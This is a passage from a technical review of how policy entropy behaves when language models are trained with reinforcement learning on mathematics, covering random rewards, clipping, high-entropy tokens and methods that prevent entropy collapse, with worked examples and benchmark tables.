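The covariance formula predicts no average change here, because random rewards are unrelated to a token's probability. Chen and colleagues explain the rise with a smaller, second-order effect. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the direction of the change depends on

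$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Entropy falls on average when $\Phi$ is positive, which happens when $\beta$ is between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises outside that range. These thresholds apply only to training without clipping.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a random update raises or lowers the first token's score by 0.5 relative to the second, with equal chance. If both tokens start at 50%, either change makes one more likely than the other, and entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.663 nats. If the first token starts at 95%, entropy falls from 0.199 to 0.138 nats when its score goes up and rises to 0.278 when its score goes down. The average is 0.208, slightly more than at the start. Language models are very certain at most positions, so random updates without clipping can raise their overall entropy.

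Clipping reversed this trend even though it affected very few tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the clipping rate averaged about 0.1% and never exceeded 0.2%. This is probably because the unclipped random updates mostly cancel out, while clipping keeps pushing in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and they take this as evidence that clipping provides no useful learning signal. But the calculation compares only sizes, so it can't rule out that small corrections in a consistent direction add up, as they do for entropy.

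Clipping also keeps training stable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, became unstable when trained on random rewards without clipping. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. Jin and colleagues saw no instability without clipping, but they used real rewards, a different model and few updates per batch.

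### Why can random rewards improve accuracy?

The rise in accuracy is surprising because coin flips contain no information about which answers are right. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier study by Shao and colleagues found large gains on MATH-500 for Qwen-Math models but not for several other model families. Other researchers suspected that Qwen-Math had been trained on the test problems, or that the gains came from how the models were tested.

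Park and colleagues suggest that random rewards mainly lower entropy, which then changes how the model reasons. Chen and colleagues argue that lower entropy is not enough and that gains depend on how strong the model is and how hard the training problems are.

Concentrating probability on the most likely answer helps only if that answer is right. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and training squares their probabilities and rescales them, as halving the temperature would. A right answer that starts at 60% rises to 69%, but one that starts at 30% falls to 16%. Lower entropy could therefore help a strong model on easy problems and harm a weak one on hard problems.

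Three results count against lower entropy as a general explanation:

- Accuracy can rise while entropy rises. Without clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 64% to 70% on MATH-500, averaged over six runs.
- Entropy can fall without a gain in accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with clipping on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy drifted up and down without meaningful improvement.
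- Park and colleagues found that entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models alike, but Shao and colleagues had found clear gains mainly in Qwen models.

The first two results are stronger evidence than the third because Chen and colleagues measured entropy and accuracy in the same experiments, whereas the third combines different studies. Together, the three results show that lower entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain, though it may still contribute in some cases.

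The evidence that model strength matters is more limited. With clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved from 66% to 74% on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only from 48% to 49%. But the two models also differ in family, size and earlier training, so strength may not explain the difference in gains. The Llama result also shows that the gains are not confined to Qwen models.

Chen and colleagues' theory doesn't fill this gap. They calculate how much advantage right answers lose when random rewards replace correct ones. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are right, the average loss is

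$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when either 14 or two are right. The paper gives the smaller loss at 14 as a reason why stronger models benefit more, but random rewards give right answers an average advantage of zero in every case. The loss is smaller for a very strong model only because the model would have learned less from correct rewards. The theory can help explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

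A more direct test would hold entropy steady during random-reward training, as Park and colleagues did by reducing the lower allowance. If accuracy still rose as much, falling entropy could not be the cause.

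## Do a few high-entropy tokens carry most of the learning?

Most of the learning seems to come from high-entropy tokens, but a model needs only some of them. Training on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy usually works about as well as training on all tokens, and training only on low-entropy tokens works badly. Training on a random fifth, which includes only some of the high-entropy tokens, also works nearly as well as training on all tokens.

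### Where the uncertainty lies in a chain of thought

Policy entropy is an average over token positions whose entropies differ widely. In the Qwen3-8B reasoning that Wang, Yu and colleagues analysed, about half of the positions had almost no entropy, and only a fifth had more than 0.672 nats, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693 nats).

The researchers then ranked the tokens that appeared more than 100 times by average entropy. The top 100 included connecting words such as "however", "because" and "thus", and words that introduce a mathematical step, such as "suppose" and "assume". The bottom 100 included word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the reasoning can take different directions there. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large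 Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports high entropy at words such as "To", "Once" and "Then".

### Different temperatures for forking tokens and the rest

Wang and colleagues tested the role of forking tokens, which they defined as those with entropy above 0.672 nats, on AIME problems. They varied the temperature either at forking tokens or everywhere else, keeping it at 1 for the rest. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense, and gave much worse results than raising it at forking tokens.

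Part of this contrast would appear even if forking tokens had no special role. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99.9%, and 100 other tokens share the rest equally. Lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, because the choice is already nearly certain. Raising it to 2 increases the chance of picking one of the other tokens from 0.1% to 24%, which would soon ruin the text. The harm from lowering the temperature at forking tokens is more informative. It suggests that some randomness helps there, perhaps because a model that always takes the most likely branch tends to repeat itself.

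### Training on the top fifth

The training experiment used DAPO's version of GRPO, which includes Clip-Higher. In each batch, only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy contributed to the update. The models trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and were then tested 16 times on each of six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Six-benchmark average, all tokens | Six-benchmark average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Change in response length |
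|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% | +37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% | +24% |

The gain grew with model size. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models can make better use of the extra exploration. Longer responses may account for some of the gain, but probably not all, since the 32B model's accuracy improved the most even though the 14B model's responses grew the most. The largest gain, 11 points on AIME 2025, is about three of the competition's 30 problems.

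The reverse test trained Qwen3-8B on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Accuracy and policy entropy were both much lower than in normal training.

The 8B model did about equally well when trained on only the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Policy entropy stayed highest at 20%, but Wang and colleagues say that other training set-ups may need a different share.

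*SPINE* (2025) argues against any fixed percentage because overall entropy differs between prompts and shifts during training. It sets a separate threshold for each response, based on how entropy is distributed within it.

### Other models and tasks

Wang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B, which initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so they fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B before reinforcement learning. Training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy again gave better results, but both versions scored so low on AIME that the researchers consider the result less convincing.

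Three later papers compared their own methods with the top-20% rule: *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025), and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The table shows average accuracy on each paper's mathematics benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

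| Paper | Model | All tokens | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 17.9% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Cao, Bai and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34.9% | 43.0% |
| Cao, Bai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.4% |

Five of the six results are close to a tie. The exception has a weak baseline, because normal GRPO lowered that model's score from 37.8% before training. The drop may be due to the limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which is short for a model that had learned to write long chains of reasoning.

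These results agree with the near-tie that Wang and colleagues found at 8 billion parameters. None of the models was larger than that, so the results don't test the bigger gains at 14 and 32 billion.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. The 32B model that Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when it learned from only the 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. *EARL* (2025) applies the same idea to Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, to avoid training on its predictable syntax.

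### A random fifth works nearly as well

If training on the top 20% of tokens matches training on all of them, the other 80% may be useless, or the tokens may largely repeat the same information, so that many different subsets would work. Li, Wu and colleagues included a random subset, which can help tell these explanations apart.

| Tokens used for updates | Four-benchmark average | AIME | MATH |
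|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 5.8% | 71.8% |
| Random 20% | 33.7% | 8.1% | 70.9% |
| Top 20% by token entropy | 34.4% | 1.8% | 74.4% |

The averages differ by less than the variation between repeated runs. A random fifth of the tokens includes only about a fifth of the forking tokens, so training can leave out four out of five forking tokens and still work almost as well. Training on the top 20% of tokens by entropy also gave the worst results on AIME, where Wang and colleagues had seen their largest gains.

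Training on only the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy left accuracy close to zero on most benchmarks and made responses almost empty. The random subset therefore probably worked because of the few high-entropy tokens in it.

*Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why random selection is safe. If a program keeps each token with a probability of one half and doubles the weight of those it keeps, the update is noisier but on average the same as one that uses every token. In the paper's experiments on Qwen3-8B, this method matched normal GRPO. Selecting by entropy, however, always leaves out the same kind of token, which changes what the model learns.

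### Why low-entropy tokens teach so little

A token that the model was almost certain to write can reveal little about why an answer succeeded or failed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, express this as a bound:

$$I(Y_t;\, r \mid \text{text so far}) \le H_t$$

The left side is the mutual information between the next token $Y_t$ and the reward $r$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a rollout has an even chance of being right, the uncertainty about its reward is 0.69 nats. Knowing a token with an entropy of 0.01 nats reduces that uncertainty by at most 0.01 nats on average.

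However, entropy is only an upper limit on how much the choice of token can reveal about whether the answer was right. In the earlier interest-rate example, the choice between "raise", "increase" and "lift" had an entropy of 0.90 nats but would probably reveal nothing about correctness.

Low-entropy tokens also have little effect on normal training, because an update barely moves the score of a token that the model was nearly certain to pick. Verma compared a model before and after reinforcement learning at 2,048 positions in mathematics problems. The 10% of positions with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the total change, and the top half for 99.8%. The comparison does not show which changes improved the model's answers.

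He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on four groups of tokens, divided by whether their entropy was above or below average and whether the answer was right or wrong. In right answers, training on low-entropy tokens improved accuracy early on, but the gains soon levelled off. It took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024. In wrong answers, training on either group improved accuracy, but high-entropy tokens did so about 1.5 times as fast.

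This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all the gains, but the two papers define low entropy differently. A few very uncertain positions raise the average, so tokens with below-average entropy can include some where the model has a real choice. The two sets of results would be consistent if moderately uncertain tokens contribute something and nearly certain ones contribute almost nothing.

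### Real decisions or free wording?

A high-entropy "forking token" often reflects a choice of phrasing rather than, as the name suggests, a choice between lines of reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the tokens used to plan the next part of a solution and found that most of them were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. But fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning, and most reflected only a choice of phrasing.

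*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly terms such as "sqrt" and "times" and formatting symbols such as line breaks. Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were common among the tokens with the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues averaged each word's entropy over all its uses, while this comparison picked out individual uses with extreme values, which may explain why their word list seems to conflict with these findings.

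Entropy can also be high when one token is clearly favoured, as *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. If one token has a probability of 0.8 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.2 equally, the entropy is 1.88 nats. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69 nats. The paper therefore uses the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is about 0.8 in the first case and zero in the second.

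Lv and colleagues instead compare the chosen token's surprisal with the entropy at its position:

$$\text{RSI} = 1 + \frac{\ln p}{H_t}$$

RSI stands for relative surprisal index, and $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. The index is zero for a token as surprising as the average and negative for a more surprising one. Training then skips tokens that are very predictable or extremely surprising. This beat normal GRPO by 2.1 to 3.3 points in the three Qwen2.5 models, but the upper limit was different for each model. The 7B model gained only 0.08 points with the 3B model's limit, so the method may need careful tuning.

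### Does training change where the model is uncertain?

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning to measure token entropy in text the trained model wrote. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy under each model overlapped by 86.7%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy changed mainly where it was already high, and it tended to rise there, which is consistent with the use of Clip-Higher.

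The overlap shows that the two models are uncertain in mostly the same places, but their most likely tokens there may differ. If training changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, the entropy stays at 0.61 nats while the most likely token changes. The overlap therefore can't show whether training has given the model new abilities.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested the choices directly by swapping tokens between models. The original Qwen2.5-32B wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, but a trained version chose the token wherever the two models' distributions differed strongly. With a version trained by GRPO, replacing about 4% of the tokens in each response (about 38 tokens) raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. With a DAPO version, replacing about 8% of the tokens (about 280) raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. In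 the opposite test, replacing about 173 of the DAPO model's tokens with the original model's choices brought its accuracy back down to 8%.

A small share of tokens can therefore account for the whole gain, but these were not always high-entropy tokens. The GRPO version differed from the original model mainly where the original was uncertain. The DAPO version also changed many choices that the original made with confidence. A comparison of two clipping settings in a smaller model suggests that Clip-Higher caused these changes to confident choices.

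The replacement tokens often looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but they changed whether the model reached the right answer. A high-entropy token that seems to affect only the wording may therefore also affect the reasoning that follows.

Even at the positions that changed most, more than 80% of the trained models' top-ranked tokens were already among the original model's top three. Training seems mostly to reorder options that were already plausible under the original model. But many small changes can together produce an answer that the original model would almost never write. If a solution depended on 38 particular tokens, and the original model gave each a probability of 0.3, the model would produce all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

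## Which training changes keep entropy from collapsing, and how well do they work?

Several changes to training reliably keep policy entropy from collapsing, but their effect on accuracy ranges from a gain of about six percentage points to a small loss. The same change can help in one paper and make no difference in another, even with the same model and training problems.

The simplest training change is to reward entropy directly. Other changes weaken the updates that reduce entropy the most, strengthen those that increase it, or keep the model close to an earlier version of itself.

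### Adding entropy to the objective

An entropy bonus adds policy entropy, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the quantity that training maximises. It is common in older reinforcement learning, but finding a weight that works for language models is difficult. For a single position considered on its own, the distribution that maximises the average advantage plus the bonus is

$$p_j \propto e^{A_j/\alpha}$$

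where $A_j$ is the average advantage of the rollouts that choose token $j$. Suppose there are two tokens, and one has an advantage 0.01 higher than the other. With a weight of 0.001, the best distribution gives the better token more than 99.99% of the probability, so the bonus does almost nothing. With a weight of 0.01 the better token gets 73%, and with 0.1 it gets 52%, which is nearly an even choice. The right weight therefore depends on how much the choice of token affects the reward, and this differs between positions, problems and stages of training.

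When the choice of token doesn't affect the reward, an entropy bonus with any positive weight favours spreading probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense. If the answers get worse as a result, every rollout for a prompt may fail. GRPO then gives them all an advantage of zero, while the bonus keeps pushing entropy up. This is probably one reason entropy can explode, rising rapidly until the model's answers become useless.

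Three sets of experiments found only a narrow range of workable weights, or none. One is by Cui and colleagues. The others are in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes training reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and *CE-GPPO* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company Kuaishou. The table shows the results at each weight.

| Source | Entropy kept falling | Entropy held steady | Entropy exploded |
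|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 0.0001, 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 0.0001 | – | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |
| *CE-GPPO* | 0.001 | – | 0.003 |

The Skywork tests in the table started from a partly trained model. In an earlier test, a weight of 0.005 had prevented collapse and improved test scores. The effect of the weight also depended on the training problems. At 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

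The Skywork developers therefore let the weight change during training:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k \le H^* \\ 0 & \text{if } H_k > H^* \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } H_k < H^* \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } H_k > H^* \end{cases}$$

Here $H_k$ is the policy entropy at step $k$, $H^*$ is a target, and $c$ starts at zero. The developers used a target of 0.2 nats and a step $\Delta$ of 0.005. If entropy stays below the target for the first three steps, $c$ reaches 0.015. A fixed weight of that size would probably make entropy explode, but this rule switches the bonus off as soon as entropy rises above the target. The formula has no lower limit on $c$, so in a run that starts above the target, $c$ would become increasingly negative unless the code stops it at zero.

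This rule kept the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B at or above roughly 0.2 throughout training. In a separate test with four updates per batch, it prevented collapse and improved test scores, but entropy was still unstable. The developers recommend the rule only for one or two updates per batch.

The results also depend on the target entropy. When Jin and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a target of 0.2, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 43.1%, below the 45.0% for plain GRPO. With the model's starting entropy of about 0.37 as the target, accuracy was 45.4%.

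### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues designed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that change the updates for only a few tokens. Both begin by scoring every token in the batch with the covariance estimate described earlier, which subtracts the batch averages from the token's log-probability and advantage and multiplies the results. A high score is meant to identify an update that would remove a lot of entropy. Clip-Cov then takes three steps:

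1. It finds the tokens with scores between two bounds, which were 1 and 5 in the main experiments.
2. It picks some of these at random, up to 0.02% of all the tokens in the batch.
3. It leaves the picked tokens out of the update.

KL-Cov selects the highest-scoring tokens, which were the top 0.2% for a 7B model and the top 0.02% for a 32B model. It keeps these tokens in the update but penalizes changes in their probabilities from when the model wrote the rollout.

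The highest scores mostly belong to penalties on rare tokens. Suppose the average log-probability in a batch is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with a probability of 1% in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 scores (−4.61 + 0.3) × (−0.58), or about 2.5, so Clip-Cov can remove it. A rewarded token can score at most 0.3 times its advantage, because log-probabilities never exceed zero. With eight rollouts per prompt, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, which limits the score to 0.79. In this batch, Clip-Cov would therefore act much like reducing the lower clipping allowance, which also cancels penalties on rare tokens.

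Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and tested them on seven benchmarks. *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library verl, lists the same results. The reported averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores, so the table shows both.

| Method | 7B, reported | 7B, plain mean | 32B, reported | 32B, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
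| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

Both methods beat Clip-Higher at both model sizes by either calculation, and their lead over GRPO is larger at 32 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the two methods rank differently depending on the calculation. The largest gains were on the AIME competitions, where KL-Cov raised the 32B model's scores by about 15 points, equivalent to solving four to five more of each year's 30 problems.

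KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where GRPO's plateaued, and its entropy curve was steadier than Clip-Cov's. Removing more tokens or strengthening the penalty raised entropy further. However, Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the resulting entropy level and accuracy, and they left open whether a best level exists.

Clip-Cov has had mixed results in other long runs. Verma reports in *What Broke & Why* that with Clip-Cov an agent's entropy fell only slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after several other attempts had failed. But in a comparison by Yu and colleagues, a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov broke down late in training, its MATH-500 accuracy dropping from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

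### Giving less weight to right answers

Jin and colleagues found that entropy collapsed when they trained on right answers alone, so they propose giving those answers less weight. Their method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss for every rewarded token by a weight between 0 and 1. One version adjusts the weight based on entropy, starting at 0 so that the model at first learns only from wrong answers. After each step, the weight rises by 0.05 if entropy is at least 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 otherwise. Two simpler versions raise the weight on a fixed schedule.

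The researchers compared it with many other remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using four updates per batch. "Random removal" drops the updates for a small random share of rewarded tokens. The last column averages a programming benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark, although the model trained only on mathematics.

| Method | Policy entropy | Mathematics | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks |
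|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 nats | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 nats | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 nats | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 nats | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 nats | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% |
| Random removal | 0.058 nats | 44.9% | 73.1% | 19.8% |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting | 0.187 nats | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |

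In a comparison of 19 training variants, reweighting had the highest accuracy on mathematics, but it led GRPO by only 0.7 points. The remedies most clearly improved pass@64, which rose by about two to five points. Removing tokens at random matched Clip-Cov's accuracy but did worse on pass@64, so choosing exactly the right tokens may not matter much for single answers.

Every remedy in the table also scored below plain GRPO on the other tasks, because of the programming benchmark. Reweighting lowered the programming score from 12.4% to 6.9% but raised the instruction-following score from 29.8% to 31.9%. A remedy that seems harmless on mathematics can therefore lower scores on other tasks.

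### STEER

Hao and colleagues use their estimate of each token's effect on entropy to set a separate weight for every token. If $\Omega_i$ is the estimated change in entropy from token $i$, its weight in their method, STEER, is

$$w_i = 0.7^{\,|\Omega_i| / \max_j |\Omega_j|}$$

The token with the largest estimated change in entropy in the batch gets a weight of 0.7, and a token with no estimated change gets 1. The researchers reduce large rises in entropy as well as large falls because they consider both harmful to stability.

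STEER stops the fall in entropy only if a few tokens cause much of it. Suppose one token's update would lower entropy by 1 unit and eight others would raise it by 0.1 each, for a net change of −0.2. STEER shrinks the large fall to 0.7 and the eight rises to a total of about 0.77, so the net change becomes about +0.07. If every rise and fall were the same size, each token would get a weight of 0.7, and entropy would still fall, but 30% more slowly.

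On six mathematics benchmarks, STEER raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 44.2% with GRPO to 48.6%, the best of 12 methods. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average rose from 42.9% to 45.2%. STEER improved scores on programming tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points. In another test with almost no clipping, it held entropy steady and reached 48.5%, compared with 44.9% for GRPO.

The second-best method at 7 billion parameters, with an average of 46.4%, was OPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that does nothing specific to counter falling entropy. Adding STEER raised OPO's average to 47.5% and improved another algorithm, RLOO, by one point. STEER's large gain over GRPO may therefore come partly from fixing problems that other algorithms don't have.

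### Balancing the two kinds of update

On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), which Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, adjusts the entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates as two groups. For each batch, it estimates how much every token's update would change entropy. It then adds up the rises, $U$, and the sizes of the falls, $D$, and calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

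OPEFO multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1 + \lambda$ and those that lower it by $1 - \lambda$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the estimated net change is zero. If the rises add up to 4 and the falls to 6, $\lambda$ is 0.2, which makes both totals 4.8 (1.2 × 4 and 0.8 × 6). OPEFO needs no entropy target, but it cannot restore entropy that the model has already lost.

It trains strictly on-policy, with one update per batch of rollouts, so clipping has no effect. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO, Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov used eight updates per batch unless marked otherwise.

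| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8% | 49.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 51.9% |

(The paper prints 48.9% and 49.2% for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on Qwen3-4B-Base, but the six scores it lists average 50.3% in both cases.)

Much of OPEFO's lead over standard GRPO comes from updating once per batch. GRPO gained about five points from that change alone, even though its entropy still collapsed. OPEFO scores about two points higher than GRPO with one update per batch, which is the fair comparison.

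It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the balancing. Xu and colleagues report that $\lambda$ stayed positive and averaged 0.001 over training, so it was at most 0.01 in at least 90% of the steps. For most of the run, OPEFO therefore changed the weight of each update by less than 1%. When they fixed $\lambda$ at 0.001, accuracy was 49.8%, no better than without balancing, although small adjustments in a consistent direction can add up. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, which inflates results and makes small gaps less reliable.

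### Larger advantages for uncertain tokens

Some researchers give larger advantages to tokens where the model is uncertain, because these often include words that direct the reasoning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, replace each token's advantage $A$ with

$$A' = A + \min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A|}{\kappa}\right)$$

With GRPO, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\kappa$ is 2. For example, if a token with an entropy of 1.5 nats is in a right answer with an advantage of 1.73, the token's advantage rises to 2.33. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, the same token's advantage rises to −0.29. A token with an entropy of 0.01 nats keeps almost the same advantage.

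This differs from an entropy bonus because the formula treats entropy as a fixed number, so training does not push the model to raise it. Cheng and colleagues explain that a larger reward at an uncertain position makes the model more certain there, which then shrinks the extra advantage. They aim for longer and deeper reasoning rather than high entropy.

The method can therefore speed up collapse instead of preventing it. Hao and colleagues point out that updates at high-entropy positions change entropy the most, so enlarging them speeds up any rise or fall already under way. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, once entropy had started to fall, it collapsed faster with this method than with plain GRPO. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy at the end of training was slightly lower with the method, at 0.017 nats compared with 0.018 without it.

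The effect on accuracy is less clear. Cheng and colleagues report higher accuracy for single answers and substantial gains in pass@k, even at very large k. Their baselines used Clip-Higher, which may have prevented the collapse that others saw. Jin and colleagues measured a gain of 0.5 points on mathematics and almost no change in pass@64. In Hao and colleagues' tests, average accuracy rose by 0.9 points for the 7B model but fell by 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

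### Restoring updates that clipping cancels

Even with Clip-Higher, a rewarded token beyond the upper bound has no influence on the update. *CE-GPPO* proposes bringing back the clipped updates at a controlled strength. The normal gradient for a token is its probability ratio $\rho$ times its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. For clipped tokens, where standard GRPO would use zero, the method replaces $\rho$ with

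$$\begin{cases} \beta_1 (1-\varepsilon) & \text{for a penalised token with } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ \beta_2 (1+\varepsilon) & \text{for a rewarded token with } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, $\beta_1$ at 0.75 and $\beta_2$ at 1, the gradient is multiplied by 0.6 for a penalised token beyond the lower bound and by 1.2 for a rewarded token beyond the upper bound. Both kinds are mostly rare tokens. Restoring the gradients from the rewarded tokens raises entropy, and restoring those from the penalised tokens lowers it, so changing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ can raise or lower entropy.

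The experiments used two Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table shows plain averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 60.8% |
| GRPO | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Clip-Higher | 52.4% | 64.5% |
| CE-GPPO, $\beta_1$ = 0.5 | 54.9% | 65.3% |
| CE-GPPO, $\beta_1$ = 0.75 | 54.1% | 67.5% |

Plain GRPO left the 7B model no better than before training, so a remedy had plenty of room to help. CE-GPPO beat Clip-Higher by 2.5 and 3.0 points with the better $\beta_1$ setting for each model size, but by only 0.8 points on the 7B model when $\beta_1$ was fixed at 0.5 for both sizes. On the 1.5B model, it also beat GSPO by only 0.6 points. GSPO calculates one probability ratio per response instead of one per token.

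Restoring clipped updates does not by itself keep entropy from collapsing. The CISPO algorithm also keeps every token's gradient and limits its size, but it does not give penalties a smaller weight. In the 1.5B test, its entropy dropped quickly late in training, and accuracy fell with it.

The best strength can change during a run. With $\beta_1$ at 0, which leaves out the clipped penalties, entropy rose slowly late in training. Raising $\beta_1$ to 0.5 after 585 of the 1,000 steps made entropy fall gradually and improved accuracy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* adjusts the clipping bounds to test three more elaborate schedules. Entropy rises and then falls in the first, falls, rises and falls again in the second, and oscillates around a declining level in the third.

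### Staying close to a reference model

A penalty on the KL divergence between the current model and a fixed reference model also keeps entropy higher. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, which has higher entropy. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and training moves them to 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence is then about 0.15 nats, and this amount, multiplied by a weight, is subtracted from the training objective.

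This penalty also limits useful changes to the model. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, it kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. The Skywork developers applied it in the second stage of training, still using the original model as the reference. It pulled the model back toward the original so strongly that the model's score on AIME 2024 barely improved, and the developers left the penalty out of all their released models.

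ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) deals with this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and resetting the optimizer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that training otherwise stalls after a few hundred steps because the growing divergence outweighs the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same resets and reports that the penalty stabilised entropy better than DAPO's techniques and a change in temperature, which only slowed the collapse.

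A reset brings the divergence back to zero, so the model can change further. But the new reference is a recent copy of the model, and its entropy may be lower than the original model's. Resets can therefore slow the loss of entropy without reversing it. Resets may also explain why the penalty helped in these long runs but not in the Skywork tests, where the reference was out of date.

### Fewer updates, higher temperature and preparation

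Developers can also slow the fall in entropy without changing the objective, by making fewer updates per batch. The Skywork developers found that entropy collapsed within a few steps with two or four updates per batch but declined gradually with one. Test accuracy improved more slowly with one update but ended higher. After 2,700 steps with one update per batch and no other measure to preserve entropy, their 7B test model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, close to the performance of the model they released.

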